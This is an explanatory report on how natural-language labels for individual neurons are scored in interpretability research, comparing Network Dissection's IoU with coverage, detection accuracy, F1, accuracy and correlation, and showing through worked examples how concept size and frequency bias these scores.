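# Evaluating natural-language labels for neurons, and the biases of coverage and overlap scores

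## What a neuron label is and how it is matched to data

A neuron label is a short description, such as "dog" or "water OR river", of the inputs that make one small part of a neural network respond. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, label thousands of neurons at a time. They mostly use a program that compares a neuron's responses with data in which someone has marked concepts such as dogs and rivers, and keeps the description with the best score for fit. Researchers use many different scores, which give conflicting results, and some favour large, common or very specific concepts whatever the neuron does.

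A wrong label can do harm. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model relies on a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A doctor who believes the label would trust the diagnosis for a bad reason.

### Neurons, maps and concepts

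A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the sum through a fixed function. Its output for a given input is called its activation. Training sets the weights without specifying what each neuron should represent, so researchers who want to label a neuron have to look for a label after training.

Most of this literature studies convolutional networks, whose basic part is a small filter that the network applies at many positions in an image. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe the first layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier, as having 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, each of which moves across the image four pixels at a time. Each filter therefore produces a grid of activations per image, called the channel's activation map. A high value in the map means that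 the image matches the filter's pattern at that position. When a method needs one number per image, researchers take the average or maximum of the map.

Researchers also call a channel a "neuron", and often use the word for other units too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that turns an input into a single number. This includes a weighted mix of neurons and a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations using many features that are each rarely active.

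The probing dataset is the set of inputs on which researchers record the activations. A concept is a named property marked as present or absent in each input. Yan and colleagues define it more precisely as a function that takes an input and returns the probability that the property is present. When humans annotate the inputs, the function returns only 0 or 1. A label is the concept that someone proposes for a neuron, and many papers call it an explanation.

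### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows or disputes. They treat each channel as a segmentation model for one visual concept and check which concept it outlines best. For this check they assembled Broden, a collection of images labeled for 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel.

Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and keep the activation map of every channel. For each channel, they pool the values from all positions in all its maps and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. The threshold differs from channel to channel, but every channel is active at the same share of positions, one in two hundred. The maps are coarser than the images, so they enlarge each map to the size of its image, interpolating between the nearest values, and then apply the threshold. The result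 is a mask of the pixels where the neuron counts as active.

Each concept has a mask too, from the annotators. The score for a neuron and a concept is their intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels where neuron and concept are both present) ÷ (pixels where at least one of them is present)

IoU divides two pixel counts, each summed over the whole dataset, so an image in which a dog fills the frame weighs more than one with a dog in the distance. Some of the collections that make up Broden label only certain kinds of concept, so an image enters the count for "dog" only if it has at least one label of the same category, in this case an object. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the channel a detector, and they measure a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

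Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, kept this method and its 4% IoU cutoff but changed some of the steps. They counted the top 1% of activations as active, took the concept masks from a segmentation model (a network trained to outline objects) instead of human annotators, and computed IoU on images held out from training. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network they had trained to recognise scenes, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours.

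### What a cutoff of 0.04 means

If a neuron is active on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept also covers 0.5% of them, only 7.7% of the active pixels have to fall on the concept to reach the IoU cutoff of 0.04. By chance, 0.5% of the active pixels would fall on the concept, giving an IoU of about 0.0025. The cutoff is therefore about sixteen times the chance level, but most people would still not call such a small overlap a match.

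Even units chosen to showcase the method have low IoUs. On the project page of *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues display ten ResNet units with IoUs between 0.087 and 0.293. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) single out bus and airplane detectors as good because their IoU exceeds 0.25.

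Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds these numbers unimpressive. The best examples overlap with their concept by about 30%, and the 0.04 cutoff is given "without further explication". In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass that cutoff, and only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit. Other concepts match too many units, with up to 37 labeled "airplane".

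Most of this is fair, but the point about the small fraction of units needs a qualification. The ratio that Zhou and colleagues plot for each network is the number of *different concepts* divided by the number of units, so 37 airplane units count once. The share of units above the cutoff is at least this ratio and may be much larger.

A low IoU can also have causes outside the neuron. Zhou and colleagues point out that the enlarged maps may be misaligned by a few pixels, and that a unit might respond to something finer than any concept in Broden, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and so score badly on "chair". A neuron confined to 0.5% of the pixels also cannot cover a large object, even if it is active only inside that object. So a low score gives the label little support, but it is also only weak evidence against the neuron.

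Bau and colleagues defend the cutoff by reporting that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That is a good reason to trust comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether a single unit with an IoU of 0.05 is labeled correctly. Another of their experiments gives better evidence on that question. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If the cutoff mostly let chance matches through, the mixtures should have passed about as often as the original units.

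Researchers still disagree about whether units above the IoU threshold are really detectors. Unit 150 in the VGG-16 network has an IoU of 9.0% with "airplane". Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By applying a simple threshold to its activation, they distinguished airplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on the rest. Gale and colleagues examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had identified as object detectors using Network Dissection, and found that they missed many of their objects and produced many false alarms.

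These results can be reconciled. Suppose unit 150 has equal false positive and false negative rates. It then fires on about 14% of the pictures without an airplane. Only two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes, so if the classes are of equal size, roughly one in 85 of the pictures that activate the unit would show an airplane. The unit clearly carries information about airplanes, but calling it a "detector" overstates how selective it is.

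### Two vectors and four choices

Network Dissection is one case of a scheme that covers nearly all of this work. Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote the evaluation methods of 19 studies in one form, which uses two lists of numbers. The activation vector lists the neuron's activation at every place in the dataset, and the concept vector lists, in the same order, the probability that the concept is present at each place. The score depends only on these two vectors.

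Their own toy example shows how it works. A neuron fires on pets, and the probing dataset consists of six pictures of animals:

| | dog | cat | dog | bear | monkey | flamingo | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| "cat" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

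IoU picks "pet", which is correct. Some other scores in common use would give "dog" or "animal" full marks as well.

Filling in these vectors requires four choices, and the first is which score to use. Network Dissection uses IoU. For neurons in language models, Bills and colleagues introduced a correlation score in 2023. A second language model predicts the activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

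A person or a model then has to supply the concept vector. Human annotators did this for Broden, and a segmentation model did it for the 2020 version. Other studies pay crowd workers to judge each picture, or ask a model that relates images to text how probable the concept is. Some use an image generator to make pictures of the concept, such as a dog, and treat those as positive examples and ordinary pictures as negative ones. All these methods produce some errors, and an error in the concept vector looks exactly like an error by the neuron.

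The level of detail in the vectors can affect how well a neuron matches a label. One entry can stand for a whole image, a single pixel, or one token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A neuron that fires on the snouts of dogs would match "dog" well if the entries are images, because it fires whenever there is a dog. It would match badly if the entries are pixels, because most of the pixels that show a dog are not on its snout.

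The last choice is the probing dataset, which can be the network's own training or validation data, a purpose-built collection like Broden, or a different set of inputs for each concept. A label can only be the best match among the concepts marked in the dataset. For example, for one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, human annotators wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection output "crosswalk".

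### Choosing a label and testing it

Researchers use the same scores to generate labels and to evaluate existing labels from any source. Network Dissection generates a label by searching a list of concepts for the one with the highest score. In evaluation, the score measures how well a given label fits the neuron.

Yan and colleagues describe the search as machine learning in reverse, because it looks for a concept that matches a fixed neuron, whereas training looks for a network that matches a fixed human concept. As in training, a match found on a finite dataset is partly luck. The neuron may happen to fire on a few of the pictures that carry a concept, which raises that concept's score above its real fit. Choosing the highest score among 1,197 concepts favours lucky matches, so the winning score is too high on average and will tend to drop on new pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore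 insist that the data used to evaluate a label should share nothing with the data that produced it.

By that standard, the IoU that Network Dissection reports for a unit is not an independent test of the label, because the same pictures were used to choose the label and compute the score. Bau and colleagues also ran a separate check in which human raters saw 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. Bau and colleagues counted only units for which an earlier human description had been confirmed. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, where units respond to colours and simple textures, the figures were 37% and 82%. The raters saw only places where the neuron fired strongly, so they could not have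 noticed if a "dog" neuron failed to respond to some dogs. The ImageNet trial of the airplane unit is a cleaner test, because it used different pictures from those used to choose the label and also counted pictures without airplanes.

For language models, writing a label and testing it are often quite different procedures. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) examines a common way of generating labels, in which a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description of them. To test the description, another language model uses it to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The feature's activation on a sentence is its highest value on any token. The description passes if the mean activation is higher for the first five sentences. Because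 the sentences are new, the description gains nothing from fitting chance patterns in the original texts. But the test is lenient, and a description that is far too broad or too narrow could still pass.

According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of this literature, an evaluation should measure both whether a description covers only things the feature responds to and whether it covers all of them.

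### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

All the labels so far describe how the neuron's activation depends on the input. Oikarinen and colleagues call these input-based labels. An output-based label describes how the network's final output changes when the neuron's activation changes. Oikarinen and colleagues think that a complete account of a neuron should describe both functions, possibly in different words.

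Freiesleben similarly holds that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present *and* removing it damages whatever the network does with the concept. An overlap score doesn't test the second condition. Bau and colleagues tested it by forcing units of their scene classifier to output zero. The four units whose removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 units lowered it to 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy over all scene classes hardly changed. In this network, a unit's label seems to match what the network uses it for, at least for the units that matter most to a class. Freiesleben was less convinced after looking at an earlier removal study from the same group, because the average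 loss for a class there was only about 8%.

In language models, the inputs that activate a feature often don't match the feature's effect on the output. *FADE* (2025), a framework for evaluating descriptions, reports that measures of the input side and the output side often correlate, but that this does not establish a causal link. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on text about competition in business and finance. When they amplify it, the model produces more language about war. A full description has to combine both observations, since the feature promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

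They also compared description methods across several language models. To test how well a description predicts a feature's effect, they amplified the feature, let the model write, and had a judge model pick the resulting texts out of three sets, two of which came from other features. Descriptions based on activating texts did best at predicting what triggers a feature but were generally worse at predicting its effect, by up to 15 to 30%. Descriptions that combined input and output evidence usually did best on both tests. More recent work separates input from output from the start. *From Input to Output* (2026) includes a score for how the output changes when a feature is stimulated. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses both activations, which show what a unit detects, and relevance scores, which also reflect how later layers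 use the unit for each class.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how common the split is in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, using 100 features from every layer. For each feature, they listed the tokens that its weights promote most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list, and the output score measures how far amplifying the feature pushes the listed tokens up in the model's prediction. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 22 has "hair" and its variants at the top of its list. Its output score is 0.808, but its input score is 0 because none of its top activating tokens are on the list. A label based on those tokens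 would probably not mention hair.

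## The scores and what each one counts

Most scores need yes-or-no entries in both vectors. Researchers therefore apply a threshold to the activations, as Network Dissection does, and call a concept present where its probability is at least one half. Every input then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the neuron is active and whether the concept is present. The common scores are ratios of the sizes of these groups. They favour different labels because they leave out different groups.

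In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, a neuron is active on 50. Three candidate labels for it are "dog", "outdoors" and "poodle". "Dog" fits 50 photographs, and the neuron is active on 40 of them. "Outdoors" fits 600, and the neuron is active on 45 of them. "Poodle" fits ten, and the neuron is active on all ten.

| Number of photographs | dog | outdoors | poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (neuron active, concept present) | 40 | 45 | 10 |
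| Neuron only | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Concept only | 10 | 555 | 0 |
| Neither | 940 | 395 | 950 |

Most people would choose "dog". The neuron misses ten dogs and fires on ten photographs without one, but "outdoors" and "poodle" fit much worse.

### Activation coverage and detection accuracy

Activation coverage is the share of the neuron's active inputs that carry the label:

activation coverage = both ÷ (both + neuron only)

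The score is 40/50 = 0.80 for "dog", 45/50 = 0.90 for "outdoors" and 10/50 = 0.20 for "poodle", so "outdoors" is the best label by this measure. The score doesn't count the 555 outdoor photographs that don't activate the neuron.

Detection accuracy starts from the label instead. It is the share of the label's inputs on which the neuron is active:

detection accuracy = both ÷ (both + concept only)

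This gives 40/50 = 0.80 for "dog", 45/600 = 0.075 for "outdoors" and 10/10 = 1.00 for "poodle". "Poodle" now scores highest because the calculation omits the 40 other photographs that activate the neuron.

Activation coverage is useful to someone who sees the neuron fire and wants to know what is in the picture. Detection accuracy is useful to someone who wants to detect dogs with the neuron, because it gives the share of dogs that would activate it. But a label can easily get a perfect score on either measure alone. The label "photograph" fits every input, so its activation coverage is 1 for any neuron. A label that fits only one photograph has a detection accuracy of 1 for every neuron that is active on that photograph.

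### IoU and F1

IoU penalises both kinds of mismatch:

IoU = both ÷ (both + neuron only + concept only)

The values are 40/60 = 0.67 for "dog", 45/605 = 0.07 for "outdoors" and 10/50 = 0.20 for "poodle".

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rewrite the denominator in a way that makes the trade-off easier to see. They add the neuron's active places to the "extras", the places where the label is present but the neuron is silent:

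IoU = overlap ÷ (active places + extras)

A given neuron has a fixed number of active places, 50 in the example, so labels differ only in their overlap and extras. Replacing "dog" with "outdoors" adds five photographs to the overlap and 545 to the extras. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" removes all ten extras but also removes 30 photographs from the overlap. In La Rosa and Gilpin's small example, the neuron is active at three of six positions, and each of three concepts covers two of those three. The concept with one extra has an IoU of 2/4, and the two concepts with two extras have 2/5.

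IoU also follows directly from the two one-sided scores:

1 ÷ IoU = 1 ÷ activation coverage + 1 ÷ detection accuracy − 1

IoU can never exceed the lower of detection accuracy and activation coverage. "Outdoors" has an activation coverage of 90% but a detection accuracy of 7.5%, so its IoU is at most 7.5%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of activation coverage and detection accuracy, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. In terms of the four groups it is:

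F1 = 2 × both ÷ (2 × both + neuron only + concept only)

The three labels have F1 scores of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.33. These numbers are higher than the IoUs but put the labels in the same order, and Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this always happens. Write U for the union, that is, both + neuron only + concept only. Then IoU is both ÷ U, and the denominator of F1 is both + U. Dividing the top and bottom of F1 by U gives:

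F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU)

F1 equals 2 − 2 ÷ (1 + IoU), so it rises whenever IoU rises. Maximising either score on the same data therefore selects the same label. Network Dissection's IoU cutoff of 0.04 is equivalent to an F1 cutoff of 0.077.

IoU and F1 always rank single pairs of neuron and label in the same order, but they can rank labelling methods differently when scores are averaged over many neurons. Suppose one method achieves an IoU of 0.50 on each of two neurons, and another achieves 1.00 and 0.05. The second method has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.50), but the first has the higher mean F1 (0.67 against 0.55).

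### Scores that use the silent inputs without the label

All the scores so far ignore the photographs where the neuron is silent and the concept is absent. Accuracy counts them as successes:

accuracy = (both + neither) ÷ all inputs

Accuracy is 0.98 for "dog", 0.44 for "outdoors" and 0.96 for "poodle". "Dog" scores highest, but the margin means little. A concept that appears in none of the photographs, such as "unicorn", would have an accuracy of 0.95, because it agrees with the neuron on the 950 photographs where the neuron is silent.

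Pearson correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. For each input, it multiplies the activation's distance from its mean by the concept's distance from its mean. It then averages these products and divides by the two standard deviations. The result lies between −1 and 1. With yes-or-no entries the formula becomes:

correlation = (both × neither − neuron only × concept only) ÷ √(active × silent × present × absent)

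Here "active" and "silent" are the numbers of inputs on which the neuron is active and inactive, and "present" and "absent" are the numbers of inputs with and without the concept. For "dog", the numerator is 40 × 940 − 10 × 10 = 37,500 and the denominator is 47,500, so the correlation is 0.79. The correlations for "outdoors" and "poodle" are 0.14 and 0.44.

The last score in this group, the mean activation difference, is the neuron's mean activation on inputs with the concept minus its mean activation on inputs without it. If activations are ones and zeros, this is detection accuracy minus the share of the remaining inputs on which the neuron is active. For "poodle" it is 1.00 − 40/990 = 0.96, against 0.79 for "dog" and 0.06 for "outdoors". The neuron is also active on 40 photographs without poodles, but these lower the score for "poodle" by only 0.04 because they are averaged over 990 photographs.

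| Score | dog | outdoors | poodle | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | outdoors |
| Detection accuracy | 0.80 | 0.075 | 1.00 | poodle |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.20 | dog |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.33 | dog |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.96 | dog |
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.44 | dog |
| Mean activation difference | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.96 | poodle |

Correlation avoids the mean activation difference's preference for "poodle" because it also accounts for how often the concept appears when the neuron is active. With yes-or-no entries, a positive correlation is the square root of the product of two differences. The first is the mean activation difference, and the second is activation coverage minus the share of silent inputs that carry the concept. These are 0.96 and 0.20 for "poodle", and 0.06 and 0.32 for "outdoors". Only "dog" has two high values,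 0.79 and 0.79. Cosine similarity, which Oikarinen and colleagues also examine, omits the subtractions and is the square root of the product of activation coverage and detection accuracy. It is 0.80 for "dog", 0.26 for "outdoors" and 0.45 for "poodle".

Inputs that neither fit the label nor activate the neuron also affect these scores differently. Adding 9,000 photographs of empty rooms to the example, none of which activates the neuron, leaves the IoU of "outdoors" at 0.07 but raises its accuracy from 0.44 to 0.94 and its correlation from 0.14 to 0.25. It is therefore hard to compare accuracies or correlations across datasets without knowing how many such inputs each contains.

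### What the threshold hides

Correlation and the mean activation difference don't need yes-or-no activations, and researchers usually compute them from the raw values. Using raw values can change which label scores higher. Suppose the neuron outputs 10 on each of the ten poodles, 2 on the other 40 photographs that activate it, and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is now 0.93 with "poodle" and 0.65 with "dog". The order has reversed because the threshold had treated 2 and 10 alike, which removed the neuron's much stronger response to poodles from the data.

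"Poodle" better predicts the size of the activation and "dog" better predicts whether the neuron fires at all, so the better label depends on what the reader wants to know. A correlation of raw activations and an IoU can therefore rank the two labels differently without either score being wrong.

The mean activation difference is in the neuron's own units, so doubling all of a neuron's outputs doubles the score but leaves the correlation unchanged. A mean activation difference of 3 might be large for one neuron and small for another. We can therefore use the raw score to rank labels for a single neuron, but not to tell which of two neurons has the better label.

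### Counting pixels and counting images

In the example so far, every entry stands for a whole photograph. With pixel entries, finding a dog and covering it are different things, as the neuron that fires on snouts showed. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measure the two things separately. They compute activation coverage and detection accuracy from pixels, and add two scores that count images:

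sample coverage = images where the active area touches the label ÷ images that contain the label

explanation coverage = images where the active area touches the label ÷ images where the neuron is active

Touching means that the two areas share at least one pixel.

To see the difference, suppose each of the 1,000 photographs has 10,000 pixels and every dog fills 4,000 of them. The neuron is active on 1,000 pixels of the dog's head in each of 40 dog photographs, and on 1,000 pixels of something else in each of ten photographs without a dog. It is then active on 0.5% of all pixels, the share that Network Dissection uses.

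| Score for "dog" | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage (pixels) | 40,000 ÷ 50,000 | 0.80 |
| Detection accuracy (pixels) | 40,000 ÷ 200,000 | 0.20 |
| IoU (pixels) | 40,000 ÷ 210,000 | 0.19 |
| Explanation coverage (images) | 40 ÷ 50 | 0.80 |
| Sample coverage (images) | 40 ÷ 50 | 0.80 |

The neuron finds 80% of the dogs, which gives a sample coverage of 0.80. Its detection accuracy is low because it covers only a quarter of each dog it finds. Sample coverage would still be 0.80 if the neuron were active on only one pixel of each of the 40 dogs it finds. Labels that fill the whole picture, such as the scene label "outdoors", also get high sample coverage more easily, because any active pixel in the picture falls within the label.

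La Rosa and colleagues' description of explanation coverage doesn't match their formula. They write that a value near one means that the neuron fires when the input includes the label. But the formula divides by the number of images where the neuron is active, so a value near one means that, when the neuron fires, its active area touches the label. In the example, "outdoors" has an explanation coverage of 45/50 = 0.90, although the neuron fires on only 45 of the 600 outdoor photographs. Sample coverage, which is 0.075 here, fits their description.

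These scores were introduced to describe more than a neuron's strongest responses. The method sorts a neuron's non-zero activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and finds a label for each band. The formulas stay the same, except that "active" now means the activation lies within the band. Network Dissection is the case with a single band that has no upper limit.

La Rosa and colleagues recommend reporting the scores together, since each "has its weak spot when taken in isolation". This works well for describing a label already chosen, but it doesn't settle how to choose one, because a label with better activation coverage may have worse detection accuracy. Their own search still chooses labels by maximising IoU.

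They also propose a score called label masking, which cannot be computed from a table of counts. They hide everything in an image except the label's region, run the network again, and use cosine similarity to compare the new activations in the neuron's active area with the original ones. If a "dog" neuron really depends on the grass around the dog, its activations should change when the grass is hidden. Counts cannot reveal this dependence if dogs and grass always appear together. But an image with most of its content hidden is unlike the network's training images, so a change in activation may partly reflect the masking itself.

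### Names that mean two things

Many papers call activation coverage and detection accuracy "precision" and "recall", but they disagree about which is which. The terms come from classification, where recall is the share of true cases that a classifier identifies and precision is the share of its predicted cases that are true. A researcher applying them here has to decide whether to treat the neuron or the label as the prediction.

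| | The label predicts the neuron | The neuron predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | recall | precision |
| Detection accuracy | precision | recall |

Oikarinen and colleagues use the label to predict the neuron's activity, and they acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues (2023) made the same choice in their work on neurons in language models. In an early study of scene classifiers, Zhou and colleagues (2015) used the neuron to predict the concept, so they called "precision" what Oikarinen and colleagues call "recall".

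Yan, Oikarinen and Weng have used both conventions. Their *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* defines recall as the share of the concept's inputs on which the neuron is active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which they wrote six months earlier, calls that share precision. The later paper also lists the 2015 study under "precision" in one section and under "recall" in another, but only "precision" agrees with its own formulas.

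The mix-up is easy to miss when a neuron and a concept are about equally common, as with "dog", where both scores are 0.80. For "outdoors", a reported recall could be 0.90 or 0.075 depending on the formula, so a reader has to check which one was used.

IoU, F1, accuracy and correlation don't have this problem, because swapping "neuron only" and "concept only" leaves them unchanged. Balanced accuracy does change, so it has two versions. When the label predicts the neuron, it averages the share of active inputs that have the label and the share of silent inputs that lack it, which gives 0.89 for "dog", 0.66 for "outdoors" and 0.60 for "poodle". When the neuron predicts the label, it averages the share of inputs with the label that activate the neuron and the share of inputs without the label that don't. The scores are then 0.89, 0.53 and 0.98, so "poodle" ranks first. Oikarinen and colleagues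 call this second version inverse balanced accuracy. With yes-or-no activations, it always ranks labels in the same order as the mean activation difference. AUC, a score based on ranking the inputs, also has two versions for the same reason.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, introduced detection accuracy because earlier work judged labels by IoU, the same score that the search for labels maximises. Detection accuracy is the number of images in which the neuron's active area overlaps the label, divided by the number of images that contain the label. It is meant to measure how consistently a neuron detects the labelled concept, however little of the concept the neuron covers.

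That is the formula for sample coverage. Two years later, La Rosa and colleagues credited "detection accuracy" to Makinwa and colleagues but computed it from pixels, and presented sample coverage as a new score. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also cite Makinwa and colleagues for detection accuracy and use the pixel formula. The formulas in the 2021 and 2023 papers have the same overlap in the numerator and the same label mask in the denominator. The only visible difference is a small "imgs" under the sums in the 2021 version.

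The head-detecting neuron's detection accuracy for "dog" is 0.80 under the 2021 definition and 0.20 under the 2023 one. Comparing figures from the two papers would therefore make a neuron look worse only because the definition changed. In the rest of this report, detection accuracy means the share of the label's places (pixels, when the data are pixel masks) where the neuron is active, and sample coverage means the image count.

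### Which studies used which score

The choice of score often depends on what data a study can collect. Activation coverage takes less work from human raters, because they only have to look at inputs that activate the neuron. In the example, that means judging 50 photographs instead of 1,000. According to Oikarinen and colleagues' catalogue of earlier evaluations, the 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues measured activation coverage, and most later studies with human raters measured it or something close to it. The human check in Network Dissection only approximates activation coverage, because its raters judged each unit's images together instead of one at a time.

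IoU requires a mask for every concept in every image, and is the standard score where such masks exist. After Network Dissection, Mu and Andreas (2020) used it to find compositional labels, which join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. La Rosa and colleagues use it in the same way for their five bands of activation. In their work on open vocabularies, La Rosa and Gilpin avoid depending on human annotators by getting the masks from a segmentation model that accepts any concept name. They report activation coverage and detection accuracy alongside IoU.

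F1 is more common for text. To compute it, Huang and colleagues measured detection accuracy on sentences that a model generated to match the label, and activation coverage on existing text that a model had annotated. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) computed F1 for weighted combinations of neurons, token by token, from labelled text.

Correlation suits methods that predict a number for each input. Bills and colleagues used it for language models, and Oikarinen and Weng (2024) used it for image models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied sparse autoencoder features using Spearman correlation. This is the correlation between the *ranks* of the real and predicted activations, so it reflects their order but not the size of the gaps between them.

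Studies that generate their own inputs tend to use detection accuracy or the mean activation difference. A generator can easily produce a hundred pictures of poodles, but those pictures can't show what else activates the neuron. Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured detection accuracy on generated images. Kopf and colleagues (2024) used the mean activation difference, and Shaham and colleagues (2024) and Singh and colleagues (2023) used close variants. The sentence test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues checks only whether the mean activation difference is positive.

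Accuracy appears mainly in work on concept bottleneck models, where the neurons in one layer learn to predict named concepts from labelled examples. Koh and colleagues (2020) reported accuracy, F1 and correlation for these neurons. The remaining studies in the catalogue use AUC or scores based on mutual information.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of these studies used one or two scores and rarely explained why they chose them. As a result, a high number in one paper may be no better than a low number in another. For the same head-detecting neuron and the same label, "dog", a study with human raters could report that the label fits 80% of the images that activate the neuron, while a study using pixel masks would report an IoU of 0.19.

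## How the size and frequency of a concept change its score

A neuron unrelated to a concept still overlaps with it by chance, and overlaps more if the concept covers more of the data. Some scores therefore favour large or common concepts whatever the neuron does. A short calculation shows how strong this effect is for each score.

### Scores for a neuron that fires at random

Suppose a neuron is active at randomly scattered places that make up a share *a* of all places, and a concept covers a share *p* of all places. If the places are pixels, *p* depends on how many images contain the concept and how much of those images it fills. A concept that appears in 10% of images and fills 5% of each of them has *p* = 0.005.

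The neuron and the concept are unrelated, so both are present on a share *ap* of the places. The neuron alone is present on *a* − *ap* and the concept alone on *p* − *ap*. Putting these shares into the formulas gives the score that each label gets by chance:

| Score | Chance level | Concept with the highest chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | *p* | the largest |
| Detection accuracy | *a* | none |
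| IoU | *ap* ÷ (*a* + *p* − *ap*) | the largest |
| Accuracy | 1 − *a* − *p* + 2*ap* | the smallest, if *a* is below one half |
| Correlation | 0 | none |

Activation coverage has the most obvious bias, which is toward common concepts. "Outdoors" fits 600 of the 1,000 photographs in the earlier example, so it scores 0.60 for a random neuron, while "poodle" scores 0.01.

On average, detection accuracy is *a* for every concept, whatever its size. But chance affects the score more when a concept is rare. If a neuron is active on a random 20% of pictures, a concept that appears in only two pictures has a 4% chance of a perfect score, while one that appears in 1,000 pictures will almost always score between 0.16 and 0.24. A search through hundreds of concepts for the highest detection accuracy will therefore tend to return a very rare one.

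The IoU formula is easier to read upside down:

1 ÷ IoU = 1 ÷ *a* + 1 ÷ *p* − 1

Raising *p* lowers the right-hand side, so the chance IoU rises with the size of the concept, whatever the threshold. It can't exceed *a*, the IoU of a label that applies everywhere. In Network Dissection *a* is 0.005, so the chance IoU is at most 0.005. If the neuron were instead active on 20% of the pixels, a concept that covers half of all pixels would get an IoU of 0.17 by chance.

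### The highest IoU a concept can reach

Size also limits how well a label can score when the neuron does respond to the concept. The best case is that the smaller of the two areas lies entirely inside the larger one, which gives:

highest possible IoU = smaller of *a* and *p* ÷ larger of *a* and *p*

| Active share *a* | Concept share *p* | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
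| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.4 |

At the tight threshold, a concept that covers half of all pixels can't score above 0.01, even if every active pixel falls on it. At the loose threshold, the small concept can't score above 0.025, which is far below what the large concept gets by chance. IoU therefore favours concepts about as large as the active area. At the loose threshold, it favours large concepts even if the neuron's activity is unrelated to them.

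Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04 is stricter for concepts that cover more pixels. If a neuron is active on 0.5% of the pixels, no concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels can pass. Colours come close to this limit, covering 9% of the pixels on average, because Zhou and colleagues gave every pixel in Broden exactly one of eleven colour names. For the neuron to pass the cutoff for an average colour, about 74% of its active pixels must be that colour, compared with 7.7% for a concept that covers 0.5% of all pixels.

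For most other kinds of concept, *a* and *p* are shares of a smaller set of images, because Network Dissection counts only images with a label of the same category. A neuron that fires mostly on objects can be active on more than 0.5% of the pixels in images with object labels, which changes the limit.

### Looser thresholds

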